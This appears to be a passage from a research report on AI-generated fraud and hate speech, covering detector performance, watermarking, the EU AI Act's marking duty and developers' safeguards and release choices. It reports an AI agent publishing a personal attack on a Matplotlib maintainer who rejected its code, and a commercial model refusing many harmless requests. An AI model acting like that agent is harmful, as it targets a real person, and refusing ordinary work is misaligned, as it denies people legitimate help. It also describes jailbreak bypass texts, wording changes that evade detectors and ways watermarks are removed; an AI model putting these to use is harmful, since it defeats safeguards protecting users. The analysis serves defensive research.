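The evidence of AI is in the code behind the emails' layout, which contained long explanatory comments and neatly labelled sections, both common in code that language models write. Microsoft says these signs suggest generative AI but don't establish how much of the campaign it produced. The company reports no victim losses. It says its software classified the emails as spam or malicious and removed some after delivery, but doesn't say how many people had already seen one.

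This campaign fits the fraudster's calculation for bulk mail. The story and invoice numbers stayed largely the same across emails, while details such as the company's and executive's names changed, and a 1990s office program could have filled those in. AI may have saved the criminals a few hours of writing and design, which is very little spread over a million emails. At a cent each, the emails would have cost about $10,000 to send, and a single victim's payment would have been nearly five times that.

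A better template could still have made the request more believable. In the criminals' fake conversation, the executive asked the supplier to send the invoice straight to the accounts department, then forwarded it himself. A careful reader might have noticed this contradiction, but the email gave a busy clerk plenty of other reasons to think the invoice was real.

Smalley (2026), in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*, presents the campaign as a sign that criminals are increasingly using AI, while repeating Microsoft's caveat. One campaign can't show an increase. The campaign was also small, at a million emails. Microsoft detected about 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first three months of 2026, or about a million every 15 minutes.

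The study that Columbia Engineering describes is better evidence of how common AI is in malicious email. Researchers at Columbia, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks examined hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had caught. They couldn't know who had written each email, so they ran three programs that estimate whether text is machine-written. They then checked how often the programs flagged emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because almost any flag on those emails had to be a false alarm.

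Researchers estimated that by April 2025 language models were writing at least 51% of spam but only about 14% of business email compromise messages, in which criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. They also found signs that attackers were using models to write several versions of the same message.

Fraudsters' costs and gains may explain part of the difference. Spammers need a lot of varied text, while someone impersonating a chief executive needs a few sentences and stands to gain thousands of dollars. But short emails give a detection program less text to analyze, so the true machine-written share of business email compromise could be higher. Both figures cover only emails that Barracuda caught, and they are more than a year and a half old. They also don't show whether fraudsters made more money from the machine-written emails than from the others.

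Criminals don't have to build all of this themselves. Muncaster (2026), in *Online Scam Volumes Double to Overtake Phishing*, reports that the security company Akamai recorded a 61% rise in phishing detections over the year to June 2026. Akamai attributed the rise to ready-made phishing kits and industrial-scale infrastructure as well as AI.

AI companies also report misuse they find on their own services. OpenAI's June 2025 report on malicious uses described a scam operation, probably based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write and translate messages offering easy online work. Anthropic's August 2025 threat intelligence report described a Telegram bot for romance scammers, with more than 10,000 monthly users, that offered Claude for writing emotionally convincing messages. Both cases involve work that a scammer has to keep doing, namely writing in many languages and replying to individuals.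 The companies choose which cases to publish, though.

### What the FBI counted

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) published separate figures for AI for the first time in its report on 2025. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, 22,364 complaints referred to AI, with losses of more than $893 million. IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in total, with losses of $20.877 billion, so those that referred to AI made up 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses.

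The average loss was about $39,900 in complaints that mentioned AI and $20,700 across all complaints. This doesn't mean that AI doubles what a fraudster can take, because investment scams tend to be expensive with or without AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that these scams accounted for $632 million of the AI losses. That was about 7% of the $8.6 billion lost to all investment scams.

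The AI figures depend on what victims noticed and chose to mention. The FBI says they may be too low, which is likely, since most people can't tell whether a machine wrote a short message. Some victims may also have blamed AI for something a person did. The complaints aren't limited to text and could refer to a cloned voice or a fake video. So losses due to machine-written text could be higher or lower than $893 million.

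IC3 recorded $3 billion in total losses from business email compromise in 2025, and $929 million from romance and similar confidence scams. Both types of fraud depend heavily on written messages. If AI made them even slightly more successful, the extra losses could be large, but whether it did can't be determined from these totals.

### Records of harassment

The FBI's loss figures count money, so they don't measure harassment. The best-known recent case began in February 2026, when a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts, turned down a code change from an AI agent. The agent then published a single blog post attacking him by name and accusing him of gatekeeping.

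This case differs from the flood of messages in the calculation above because the agent wrote about one identifiable person and put the result where his colleagues and future employers could find it. The harm had little to do with the price or amount of text. The case was new because software could look up a stranger's work, write a personal attack and publish it, all as part of a dispute over code. A generator like the one behind PersonaHate, which writes statements about groups of people, could not have done this without much more software.

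### Why missing reports prove little

None of these accounts points to a generator that researchers built for augmentation. OpenAI and Anthropic describe misuse of their own general-purpose models, and the Matplotlib case involved a general-purpose agent. Microsoft did not identify the model behind the invoice emails. The FBI and Barracuda figures don't identify individual generators, so a research generator could have written some of the messages involved.

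Criminals may have little use for such a generator because a general-purpose model is easier to find and does more, which would explain the lack of recorded cases. But misuse could also happen without leaving a public record. Most fraud victims never complain to an authority, and those who do have only the message, from which they can't tell which model wrote it. If someone downloads a model and runs it at home, the developer has no log of how it was used.

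The lack of reported misuse is weak evidence that none has occurred. If there were a 1% chance that someone would trace any given case to a research generator and publish the finding, the chance of seeing no reports would be about 90% after ten cases and about 37% after 100.

The lack of reports is stronger evidence against conspicuous misuse than against misuse that is hard to notice. If each case had a 50% chance of exposure, ten cases would almost certainly have produced at least one report. GPT-4chan's bots filled a public message board, and users noticed them within days. A fraudster who uses a borrowed generator to write a few hundred emails a week would be much harder to trace.

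## Can software catch generated abuse and fraud?

In tests, detectors catch much of machine-written hate speech and score better on it than on human-written hate speech. Most detectors do worse on machine-written phishing than on human-written phishing, and a detector that handles one language model's emails well can miss nearly all of another's. Training on generated text probably narrows the gap, though few studies have tested this for fraud. Software that looks for machine authorship, including watermark detectors, is a poor filter for abuse and fraud because honest people write with AI too.

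### Harm and authorship

The detectors described so far are harm detectors, which look for abuse or fraud whether a person or a language model wrote the message. An authorship detector instead estimates whether a language model wrote a message, harmful or not.

An authorship flag's usefulness to a filter depends on how often criminals and honest people use AI. The flag raises the odds that a message is harmful by a factor equal to the share of harmful messages that are machine-written divided by the share of honest ones that are. The table uses the Columbia study's estimates that 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise messages are machine-written. It assumes a perfect authorship detector and a base rate of 1% for each.

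| Share of honest email that is machine-written | Chance that a flagged email is spam | Chance that a flagged email is business email compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.3% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 75% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Once half of honest email is machine-written, flagging an email as machine-written gives almost no evidence about whether it is spam. For business email compromise, the flag becomes useless when 14% of honest email is machine-written. Above that share, it is weak evidence that the email is honest.

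Authorship detection still has other uses. A moderator, for example, could take it as a hint that one person is running fifty hostile accounts.

### Hate speech

In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) built the collection of machine-written text on which Zhang and colleagues later tested PersonaHate. Shen's team sent six language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, six short requests about each of 34 identity groups, three negative and three neutral or positive. The team repeated each request several times, both with the models' safety rules in place and with the rules bypassed.

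Two researchers labelled each of the 11,016 responses, and a third settled disagreements. Removing refusals left 7,838 texts, 3,641 of them hateful. About nine in ten of the hateful texts came from models with their safety rules bypassed.

The researchers then ran eight widely used detectors on these texts and on human-written posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. The table shows F1 scores, averaged over hateful and harmless texts, for the four best detectors and the weakest one.

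| Detector | All generated text | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human-written posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 86.4 | 84.0 | 82.4 | 74.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 85.2 | 90.5 | 65.8 | 63.2 |
| LFTW | 82.5 | 84.4 | 71.0 | 66.0 |
| Google Perspective | 82.1 | 87.8 | 62.1 | 67.9 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 73.0 | 70.0 | 58.4 | 54.3 |

All eight detectors did better on the generated texts than on the human posts. Shen and colleagues found that the human posts were more varied, which probably explains part of the difference. Models also tend to be explicit when plainly asked for a statement about a named group, whereas people on social media use in-jokes and reply to things that aren't in the detector's input.

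GPT-4 was the exception, in large part because of false alarms. Swearing appeared in 53% of its harmless texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective correctly classified 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. *HateDay* found the same confusion between hate and rudeness in real tweets.

Nearly half of the texts in this test were hateful, so the scores look better than they would on a real platform. TweetHate caught 80.8% of the hateful texts, and its precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 8.5% of the harmless ones. If 100 out of 10,000 messages were hateful, it would catch 81 of them and wrongly flag about 840 others, so only about 9% of the flagged messages would be hateful. The true figure would probably be higher, because every harmless text in HateBench is about an identity group and many contain swearing, which should make them harder to classify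 than ordinary posts.

### Repeating the test in 2026

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with the same six models and three newer ones. The researchers collected 16,524 responses, too many to label by hand, so they used GPT-5-mini to label them. Its labels matched the human ones for 86.4% of the original texts and 87.6% of a sample of 900 new ones. Most of its errors came from labelling harmless texts as hateful.

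The detectors scored about the same on the original texts as they had in the original study. TweetHate again came first, with an F1 of 84.4. The original study reported a score two points higher, but the two papers calculate F1 differently. Most of the replication's scores match the F1 for hateful texts alone, and by that measure TweetHate scored 84.8 in the original study.

The detectors again did much worse on human-written posts, where F1 ranged from 47.2 to 66.3. Every detector again did worse on GPT-4's texts than on GPT-3.5's, but the replication exaggerates this gap because it uses F1 for hateful texts alone. That score tends to be lower where hate is rarer, and 31% of GPT-4's texts were hateful, compared with 72% of GPT-3.5's. The original study's averages are less sensitive to how common hate is, and most of them also show a large gap.

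It remains unclear whether detectors perform even worse on text from models newer than GPT-4. Becker and colleagues write that detectors do worse on GPT-5, but the judge labelled nothing hateful from either of the newer OpenAI models they tried, so a low score could only reflect false alarms. OpenAI's newer moderation model did best on the new collection as a whole, but an OpenAI model had also labelled that collection, so the two may just classify hate in similar ways.

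The replication also found a problem with thresholds. Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one by someone who was glad to be gay. Most of the other detectors made similar mistakes. The researchers had set each detector's threshold to maximize its overall F1, and the problem disappeared when they went back to the original study's results. With a threshold that works well on average, a detector can therefore block harmless texts by the people it is supposed to protect.

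Both teams found that automated wording changes got most hateful texts past the detectors, and OpenAI's newer moderation model was only slightly harder to evade.

### Phishing

In their review, Chen and colleagues tested ten phishing detectors, five from academic papers and five from industry. They ran each one as released, without retraining, on public collections of human-written and machine-written email.

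They scored the detectors with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four cells of a table of results, including the harmless messages that a detector correctly leaves alone:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of harmful messages the detector catches, and FN is the number it misses. TN is the number of harmless messages it passes, and FP is the number it wrongly flags. A perfect detector has an MCC of 1, guessing gives about 0, and a detector that is always wrong has an MCC of −1. The detector in the first section, with 80 catches and 198 false alarms, has an MCC of 0.47.

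Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on machine-written email. SecureNet, the best on human-written phishing, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. If a test had equal numbers of phishing and harmless emails and the detector made errors equally often on both, its error rate would rise from 11% to 24%. The one detector that improved, Email Agent, rose only from 0.22 to 0.27. At least five of the ten scored below 0.25 even on human-written email, so their scores could not drop much.

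Chen and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of machine authorship, because the human-written and machine-written emails came from different collections. These may differ in age, topic and the kind of harmless email they include. Such differences can be large. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) trained their detector on phishing emails dated 2005 to 2014 and honest emails from Enron's archive of 1997 to 2001. The detector could use anything that changed between those periods to tell the two apart, which wouldn't help it with email written today.

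Two other comparisons by Chen and colleagues avoid this problem. In one, software reworded the same 1,600 phishing emails in three ways, and the choice of method significantly changed how many the detectors caught. The other kept the instructions the same and changed only the language model, and SecureNet's MCC ranged from 0.19 to 0.64 across six models.

On one model's emails, SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the phishing, while another detector, XGBoost, caught 87.8%. Both had an MCC of about 0.20 on those emails, so XGBoost must also have flagged many harmless ones, and its higher catch rate doesn't make it the better choice.

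Generated phishing is hard to detect partly because language models make harmless email more persuasive too. Chen and colleagues scored emails on 21 pairings of persuasion techniques, such as an appeal to authority combined with friendliness. In human-written email, phishing scored higher than harmless email on every pairing. In machine-written email, it scored higher on only two and lower on twelve. A detector trained to treat warm, persuasive email as suspicious will have trouble with harmless email written by a chatbot.

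### Does training on generated text close the gap?

The case for augmenting training data with generated text is strongest when attackers use language models themselves. The generated examples are then close to what the detector will face, whereas examples generated to make up for a shortage of real ones are imitations of it.

PersonaHate provides the best evidence that software can catch generated hate speech, because training on it clearly improved four existing detectors on HateBench's machine-written text. PersonaHate appeared in 2026 and HateBench's six models are much older, so the gain probably carried over to a different set of generators. But both collections consist largely of short statements that models wrote on request about 34 identity groups, so the improvement might be smaller on machine-written replies in a real argument.

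Most of the available results for phishing concern adversarial training, in which a program alters messages until the detector misclassifies them, and the detector then trains on the altered messages with the correct labels. Kulal and colleagues cite a study in which this raised a phishing classifier's F1 from 86.2 to 91.7. The gain is useful, but it is a single result for one classifier, and adversarial training usually works best against the kind of alteration used in training.

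Duan, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Fight Poison with Poison*, applied the same idea to authorship detection. One program rewrites machine-written text to sound more human, the detector trains on the rewrites, and the two improve in turn. The resulting detector had an average F1 of 93.7, 4.95 points above earlier detectors. Four kinds of attack fooled it 10.0% of the time on average, 3.66 percentage points less often than earlier detectors. Some of the earlier detectors had also been trained adversarially, but their performance still fell close to chance when a model rewrote the text to sound human.

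The extra training helped most when examples were scarce. On one of the four collections in the study, the new detector scored 99.5 with 32 examples, compared with 83.8 for an ordinary detector. With 64 examples, the two were almost level, at 99.8 and 99.4. Augmentation for harm detectors showed the same pattern. These results don't show that the method would work for fraud, because the detector learned to recognise machine authorship, not deception.

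An attacker can also switch to a different generator from the one used to produce the training examples. Chen and colleagues' comparison of six models is the closest test of this for phishing. Its scores varied widely, which suggests that a detector trained on one model's emails could do badly on another's. But they didn't retrain any of the detectors, so the comparison doesn't show how much training on one model's emails would still help against another's. PersonaHate's comparison of one generator with eight suggests that training on text from several would help.

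### How a watermark works

Ordinary authorship detectors look for habits of style, which change from model to model and which people sometimes share. A watermark is a pattern that the developer adds on purpose. Suppose a model is writing the club's newsletter and has got as far as "The new gnome looks rather". It could continue with "cheerful" or "jolly", and either would do. A simple watermark uses such choices in four steps:

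1. Software combines a secret key with the last few words to divide the possible next words into a favoured half and an unfavoured half. The division changes with every new word.
2. Where several words would fit, the model picks from the favoured half more often than it otherwise would.
3. To test a text later, somebody with the key works out the same divisions again and counts how many words fall in the favoured half.
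4. Text written without the key should score about 50%. A much higher count suggests that the watermarked model wrote it.

A watermark needs a fairly long text to be detected reliably. If 130 of 200 words are favoured, the chance of that happening by luck is less than one in 50,000. For the same share of a 20-word text, 13 words, the chance is about one in eight.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a subtler version, based on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Claude normally uses a random number to choose between suitable words. With the watermark, the key and the preceding words determine that number, so "jolly" should turn up as often as before. The test checks whether the sequence of choices fits the key. The watermark can't mark a word when only one is right, as in the answer to a sum or the title of a famous book.

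### Why watermarks don't stop abuse

The software adds the watermark as it picks each word. Someone who downloads an open-weight model controls that step and can run the model without a watermark. Downloadable models generated nearly all of PersonaHate's hateful texts, so a watermark applied only by hosted services would not have marked them.

Paraphrasing also removes a watermark, because the new words were not chosen using the key. Anthropic acknowledges that light editing will probably leave some of the watermark in place, but a complete rewrite will destroy it.

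Many harmful messages are too short to watermark well. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an explanation from Kalina Bontcheva, a University of Sheffield professor who helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking. She said that watermarking harms the quality of very short texts, and that the threshold was set at 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). The median response in HateBench was 50 words long.

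Even a watermark that survives identifies only the tool. A newsletter that Claude has translated carries a mark throughout, because Claude chose every word. Proofreading usually changes too little for the mark to be detected, but Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that human writing can trigger a detection after Claude has only corrected or formatted it. A filter that blocked marked messages would especially harm people writing in a second language.

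Most filters couldn't run the watermark test. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company offers watermark detection only to certain organisations, such as regulators, police, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some businesses that need to check their own output. The list doesn't include email services or social networks that want to filter messages. Each developer also has its own key, so a filter would need access to a separate test for every company's models.

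### The EU's marking duty

Watermarks have spread quickly because of European law. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can read. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the Act's text, which says the marking must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible. The duty doesn't cover tools that only help with standard editing or that leave the user's material substantially unchanged. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime are also exempt.

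The marking duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026. An amending law gave providers of older systems until December 2, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). That date has passed, so both groups must now comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. Content already in circulation before August 2 doesn't need a mark, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

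A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on June 10. The code calls for several layers of marking, including digitally signed information attached to files, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Anthropic says the code has around 190 signatories, and the European Commission names Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. Anthropic has since added text watermarks to both its older and new models.

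Meta and Mistral have also released models that people can download. A company can watermark the text its own service generates, but not the output of copies that people already run on their own computers.

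## What safeguards do the builders use, and do they hold?

Companies that run commercial models have the safeguard with the best evidence. In a 2026 test, three OpenAI models produced no hate speech in response to requests that had worked on GPT-4 a few years earlier. Builders of augmentation generators mostly rely on terms of use, request forms and withholding data. These limits probably deter casual misusers, and they help keep harmful text out of other models' training data. Nobody has shown that they stop a determined misuser, and some papers print material that their release terms restrict.

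### Refusals

A company that runs a model on its own computers can train the model to refuse harmful requests and can check what customers send and receive. PersonaHate gives an unusually direct comparison of how much difference this makes, because Zhang and colleagues sent the same 155,380 requests to three commercial models and five open-weight ones. Half the requests asked for unfavourable statements about a group and half for favourable ones.

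| Models | Requests answered | Share of answers that were hateful | Hateful texts per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model that answered least | 12.3% | 4.3% | 5 |
| Commercial model that answered most | 70.5% | 3.6% | 25 |
| All three commercial models | 34.3% | 3.7% | 13 |
| Open-weight model that answered least | 67.1% | 17.5% | 117 |
| Open-weight model that answered most | 99.2% | 18.7% | 186 |
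| All five open-weight models | 81.3% | 16.4% | 134 |

The last column matters most to someone who wants to misuse these models, and its figures differ tenfold between the two groups. Refusals explain only part of that difference. One commercial model answered more often than the most reluctant open-weight model, but its answers were hateful only about a fifth as often. It seems to have answered many requests with milder text than requested.

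Some refusals are also hard to spot. After deleting the plain ones, Zhang and colleagues ran a second check for answers that came with a disclaimer or discussed hate speech in the abstract. This check flagged another 8.6% of the outputs overall, and 14.0% for one commercial model. Such answers would be useless to a harasser, but a researcher has to remove them before training a detector.

The model that refused most often also refused many harmless requests. Even if all its answers were to requests for favourable statements, it answered less than a quarter of those requests. The wording around the requests may have triggered these refusals, but anyone who needed harmless examples for a detector would still have got very few.

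Becker and colleagues' repeat of HateBench shows how refusals have changed over time. They sent each of nine models 1,836 requests, half of them for negative statements. They sent a third of the requests unchanged and put each of the others inside one of two published texts designed to bypass safety rules, the same two used in the original study.

| Model | Who runs it | Hateful texts, original study | Hateful texts, 2026 study | Refusals, 2026 study |
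|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 1,079 | 455 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 312 | 0 | 1,137 |
| GPT-5-nano | OpenAI | not tested | 0 | 1,521 |
| GPT-OSS | The user | not tested | 0 | 1,520 |
| Mistral-Instruct | The user | not tested | 1,253 | 6 |
| Four older open-weight models, out of 7,344 | The user | 2,241 | 3,346 | 344 |

The language model that judged the 2026 texts tended to label too many as hateful, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain the zeros. Becker and colleagues also checked 100 responses from each model by hand and found no errors for GPT-5-nano or GPT-OSS.

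The zeros show that these models resist two old and widely known bypass texts. OpenAI had plenty of time to train against them, and someone with a new method might do better. One of the two texts still worked on GPT-3.5.

GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS did not simply refuse everything. They gave 315 and 316 harmless answers, and the test contained 306 plain requests for something neutral or positive. Those totals fit a model that answers the plain harmless requests and refuses nearly all the others, which is close to what a provider would want. (Other combinations would give the same totals.)

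Mistral-Instruct produced 1,253 hateful texts, although only 918 of the requests it received were for a negative statement. At least 335 of the hateful texts came from requests for a neutral or positive one. The judge's tendency to over-label may explain some of these. The bypass texts probably explain many of the rest, since they tend to make a model abusive whatever it is asked.

Developers can build refusals into open-weight models, which people download, as GPT-OSS demonstrates. In 2024, researchers found an open-weight Llama 2 model more restrictive than GPT-3.5. But anyone with a copy of such a model can retrain it to remove the refusals, and the developer can't restore them in that copy. The developer also can't update downloaded copies after learning of a new bypass text. Both studies tested the same versions of the four older open-weight models in the table, so those models had certainly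 not become safer between the studies.

Their apparent rise from 2,241 hateful texts to 3,346 is harder to explain. The judge's over-labelling probably accounts for part of it. The HateBench team also counted far more refusals than Becker and colleagues did, 2,054 against 344. Becker and colleagues could not find out why, because the files the HateBench team had shared left out those refusals.

### Monitoring and bans

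A provider can also watch what an account does over weeks. Software scores the requests and answers for signs of misuse, staff review the accounts with the worst scores, and the company warns or bans the customer. Welsh and Edwards relied on this safeguard in 2023.

Refusals make monitoring easier because they force a misuser to send more requests. At PersonaHate's rates, someone who wanted 1,000 hateful texts would have to send about 78,000 requests to the commercial models, but only about 7,500 to the open-weight ones. An account that sent 78,000 requests for opinions about minorities would be easy to notice. The misuser could spread the requests over many accounts, but that takes more work and may cost more.

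A phisher is harder to notice, because a request for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice looks the same whether or not the invoice exists, and a fraudster who sends everyone the same email needs only one. Monitoring should therefore work better against people who need a lot of openly abusive text, or who keep returning for help with their victims' replies. The Cambodian job scam that OpenAI reported in 2025 and the Telegram bot for romance scammers that Anthropic reported that year both involved such repeated use. The reports show that the companies catch some misuse, but not what share.

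Bans are limited because a banned customer can open another account or download a model. No published figures show how many do. A ban probably hinders a beginner more than an organised group, which can replace accounts in bulk and pay somebody to set up its own model.

A researcher building a hate speech detector looks much like a harasser to a monitoring system. Zhang and colleagues sent a total of 466,140 requests to the three commercial models. One way to avoid this problem is to tell the company beforehand, as Welsh and Edwards did. Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write test cases for hate speech detectors in *GPT-HATECHECK*, and one of the three researchers had access through OpenAI's Researcher Access Program. Under such an arrangement, the provider knows who is sending the requests and why, but it also decides which research can go ahead.

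Relying on a provider also makes results harder to reproduce. Jin and colleagues warned that OpenAI would retire the version of GPT-3.5 they used in June 2024, and that later changes to the model could affect attempts to reproduce their work. If a new version refuses the requests, researchers can't use it to generate the same kind of test cases.

### When the safeguard stops the defender

Refusals also affect which models researchers can study. Yuan and colleagues had to leave out OpenAI's GPT models, which refused to play a scammer, so their study can't show how those models would behave if a fraudster got them to cooperate. Among the remaining models, the conversations that broke down, mostly because of safety rules, lasted fewer than three turns on average. The longer transcripts therefore overrepresent the models and stories that the safety rules allowed.

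Researchers can avoid the problem by running a model themselves. In *An Expanded Synthetic Conversation Dataset for Multi-Turn Smishing Detection*, Lochstampfor and Roy (2026) used two copies of an open-weight model to simulate smishing, which is phishing by text message. One copy played a scammer and the other an elderly target. They produced 10,985 conversations covering eight kinds of scam on two workstations with consumer graphics cards. They said they avoided commercial services because they wanted freedom to research simulated scams, no charge per conversation, and a model that would stay the same.

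The local model was less capable and often failed to follow its instructions. In simulated kidnapping scams, targets that were supposed to be highly sceptical gave in under emotional pressure. In about 22% of the conversations in which the scammer posed as a government official, the model kept generating dialogue after it should have stopped. An automatic check flagged 46.5% of the kidnapping conversations for faults such as repetition, even after cleaning. A fraudster with the same equipment could run a local model just as freely, but this one would produce the same faults.

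When commercial models refuse their requests, some defenders switch to the same downloadable models that a misuser would choose. They get lower-quality text and lose the provider's monitoring, which matters if someone else gets hold of the finished system.

### What the builders release

Builders of these generators have to decide how much to publish. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIPTMIND*, chose one of the strictest arrangements and kept their model inside a closed police network. They trained it on Korean phone scams to predict what a scammer will say next, so that it can warn the person on the other end of the line, but it could also supply a scammer with lines to say.

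The table compares this with five other decisions.

| Project | Restriction | Misuser it may stop | Misuser it doesn't stop | Cost to other researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Terms of use, no open interface for generating hate, prompts edited where necessary | Someone who can't run the code, or who has a reputation to lose | An anonymous person who can run it | Edited prompts may give different results |
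| Casula and Tonelli | Code and texts only for researchers who ask | A casual copier | Someone who rebuilds the system from the paper | About 550 hours of processor time to start again |
| Jin and colleagues | A request form, with a review of each application | Someone with no plausible reason to ask | Someone who invents a good reason | Delay, and reliance on the authors to answer |
| Becker and colleagues | A gated archive | A casual downloader | An approved user who passes the files on | Permission needed to check the labels |
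| Yuan and colleagues | Full dialogues withheld, placeholders for real details | Someone looking for a ready-made script | Someone who has a model write a new one | No independent check of how the scams ended |
| Kim and colleagues | Model confined to a police network | Anyone who wants the finished model | Someone who trains another on similar data | No outside test of the model |

Terms of use work best on people who can be identified and have something to lose. A company that builds a product on PersonaHate will probably respect a clause that limits the data to detection and safety research, because it could be sued or lose customers if it didn't, but an anonymous harasser has little reason to follow it.

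The decision not to offer an open interface stops a different group, people who would type a request into a website but wouldn't install anything. This group could be large, though coding assistants make installation easier every year. Researchers lose almost nothing without the interface, because they need the code anyway.

Zhang and colleagues publish the code for their whole pipeline, the speaker descriptions, and a representative part of the training set. They withhold most of the finished texts, which a capable misuser needs least because they are the easiest part to replace. Researchers can generate a similar collection, but the restriction prevents them from checking the labels on the original.

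Editing the prompts could harm reproducibility more than it seems, because a small change in wording can alter what a model writes. Lochstampfor and Roy tried to get rid of some stray punctuation by adding examples of it to the instructions and telling the model not to produce it, but the punctuation went from about 15% of the scammer's turns to about 40%. If such a minor edit can do that, a team working from cleaned-up prompts can't tell whether a different result comes from the model or from the editing.

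### Request forms and gated archives

Casula and Tonelli restrict access mainly to keep their generated hate speech out of the training data of future language models, rather than to stop harassers. Companies collect that data by copying large parts of the web, and the software they use doesn't write to authors to ask for files, so even a very lenient gate would keep it out.

The same gate is much weaker against people. Casula and Tonelli acknowledge that someone could use their technique to hurt the groups they want to protect, but also say that their paper gives all the details needed to reproduce the results. The gate therefore leaves a lazy misuser with all the work to do, but only delays a capable one. Casula and Tonelli used about 500 hours of processor time to generate their eight million texts and another 50 to train the models. A harasser would need far fewer texts, but a researcher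 repeating the whole comparison would need that many.

Jin and colleagues planned to review each request and grant access only for plausible uses. Having to name an employer on a request form may deter casual misusers, but a fraudster can lie about doing research. Reviewers can check that an applicant works at a university, but they can't check how the applicant will use the files later.

A strict committee would turn away more impostors, but also more students, independent researchers and people at institutions it has never heard of. Jin and colleagues found that HateBERT, an established detector, did worse on the generated tests than on an older, hand-designed set for ten of thirteen kinds of hateful message. The people who run small detectors most need to know this, and the committee might reject them for lacking an academic address.

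It is also unclear how strictly the plan was followed. The paper describes the request form in its ethics section, but according to a footnote on its second page, the code and dataset are available in a public repository. The repository may have directed people to a form, or the authors may have changed their minds. If the files were in the repository, someone who found them there and wanted to misuse them would have no reason to apply.

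### Withholding and confinement

Yuan and colleagues went further and withheld the full dialogues, at least for now, because someone could use them to train or improve a malicious model. They share only totals and a classification of the scammers' tactics. Withholding the dialogues stops anyone from copying them, which no form can guarantee, but someone could still generate similar ones by having two models talk to each other. The scam types in the study came from descriptions that China's Ministry of Public Security had already published.

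Without the dialogues, outsiders can't check the reported outcomes. Two annotators reviewed each dialogue and corrected the model's own report of whether the scam had succeeded. Nobody in the simulation has any money, so deciding what counts as success takes some judgement, and another team might have defined it differently.

If a placeholder replaces the bank account number in a scam dialogue, a researcher can still see how the scammer builds up pressure. In a training set, though, a detector might learn to identify scams by the placeholder, which real scam messages don't contain. A builder could avoid this by replacing the placeholders with invented details before training, which would still leave nothing in the text that leads to a real account.

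ScriptMind's police network offers the most protection of these arrangements, if it is secure. It also protects the victims whose calls the police had recorded, although the researchers worked from data with the personal details removed. But the calls came from an already public collection of 571 cases, and training took about 30 hours on two data-centre processors, or about $120 at the $2 per processor-hour assumed earlier for PersonaHate. Someone with the right skills could train a rough substitute without access to the police network.

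Confining the model to a network makes a very promising result hard for outsiders to judge. The best version of the model classified 98% of the test conversations correctly, compared with 90% for a version of GPT-4o. All the scams in the test involved someone posing as a prosecutor, and all the harmless calls were from police officers issuing a genuine summons. Only people with access to the network can test whether the model raises false alarms on other harmless calls, such as one from a bank or a worried grandson.

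### What openness buys

Some builders release everything. In *ToxiCraft*, Hui, Guo and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to expand small collections of abusive posts. They made the enlarged datasets public so that others could reproduce their work, and because older datasets decay.

Twitter's rules allowed researchers to share the identification numbers of tweets but not the text, so anyone who wanted a dataset had to download the tweets again. When Hui and colleagues tried this with a well-known collection from 2016, at least 40% of the tweets in the positive class were no longer available. The rule protected people's ability to delete what they had written, but it also gradually removed the most important part of the dataset, because users and platforms tend to delete abusive tweets.

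A request form can fail in a similar way. Authors change jobs, their email addresses stop working, and ten years later nobody is left to approve an application. An archive run by an institution should last longer than an arrangement that depends on one doctoral student. Becker and colleagues put their files on Zenodo, a public research archive that can restrict access to records, but someone still has to answer the requests.

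Their replication also shows that partial sharing slowed the check on HateBench but didn't prevent it. They had the HateBench texts and labels, but not the code for generating the texts, labelling them or running the detectors, so they had to write their own. This took extra work, and some differences between the two studies could come from the code. They still confirmed most of the original findings.

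### What the methods section gives away

A paper's methods section can disclose what the builders withhold from release, because it has to explain what they did and a generator is largely a set of instructions. Zhang and colleagues say they will edit prompts where necessary before release, but their paper already contains the kind of material that such editing would remove. Kim and colleagues keep their model on a closed network, but an appendix to their paper sets out a structured scam script that they used in an experiment.

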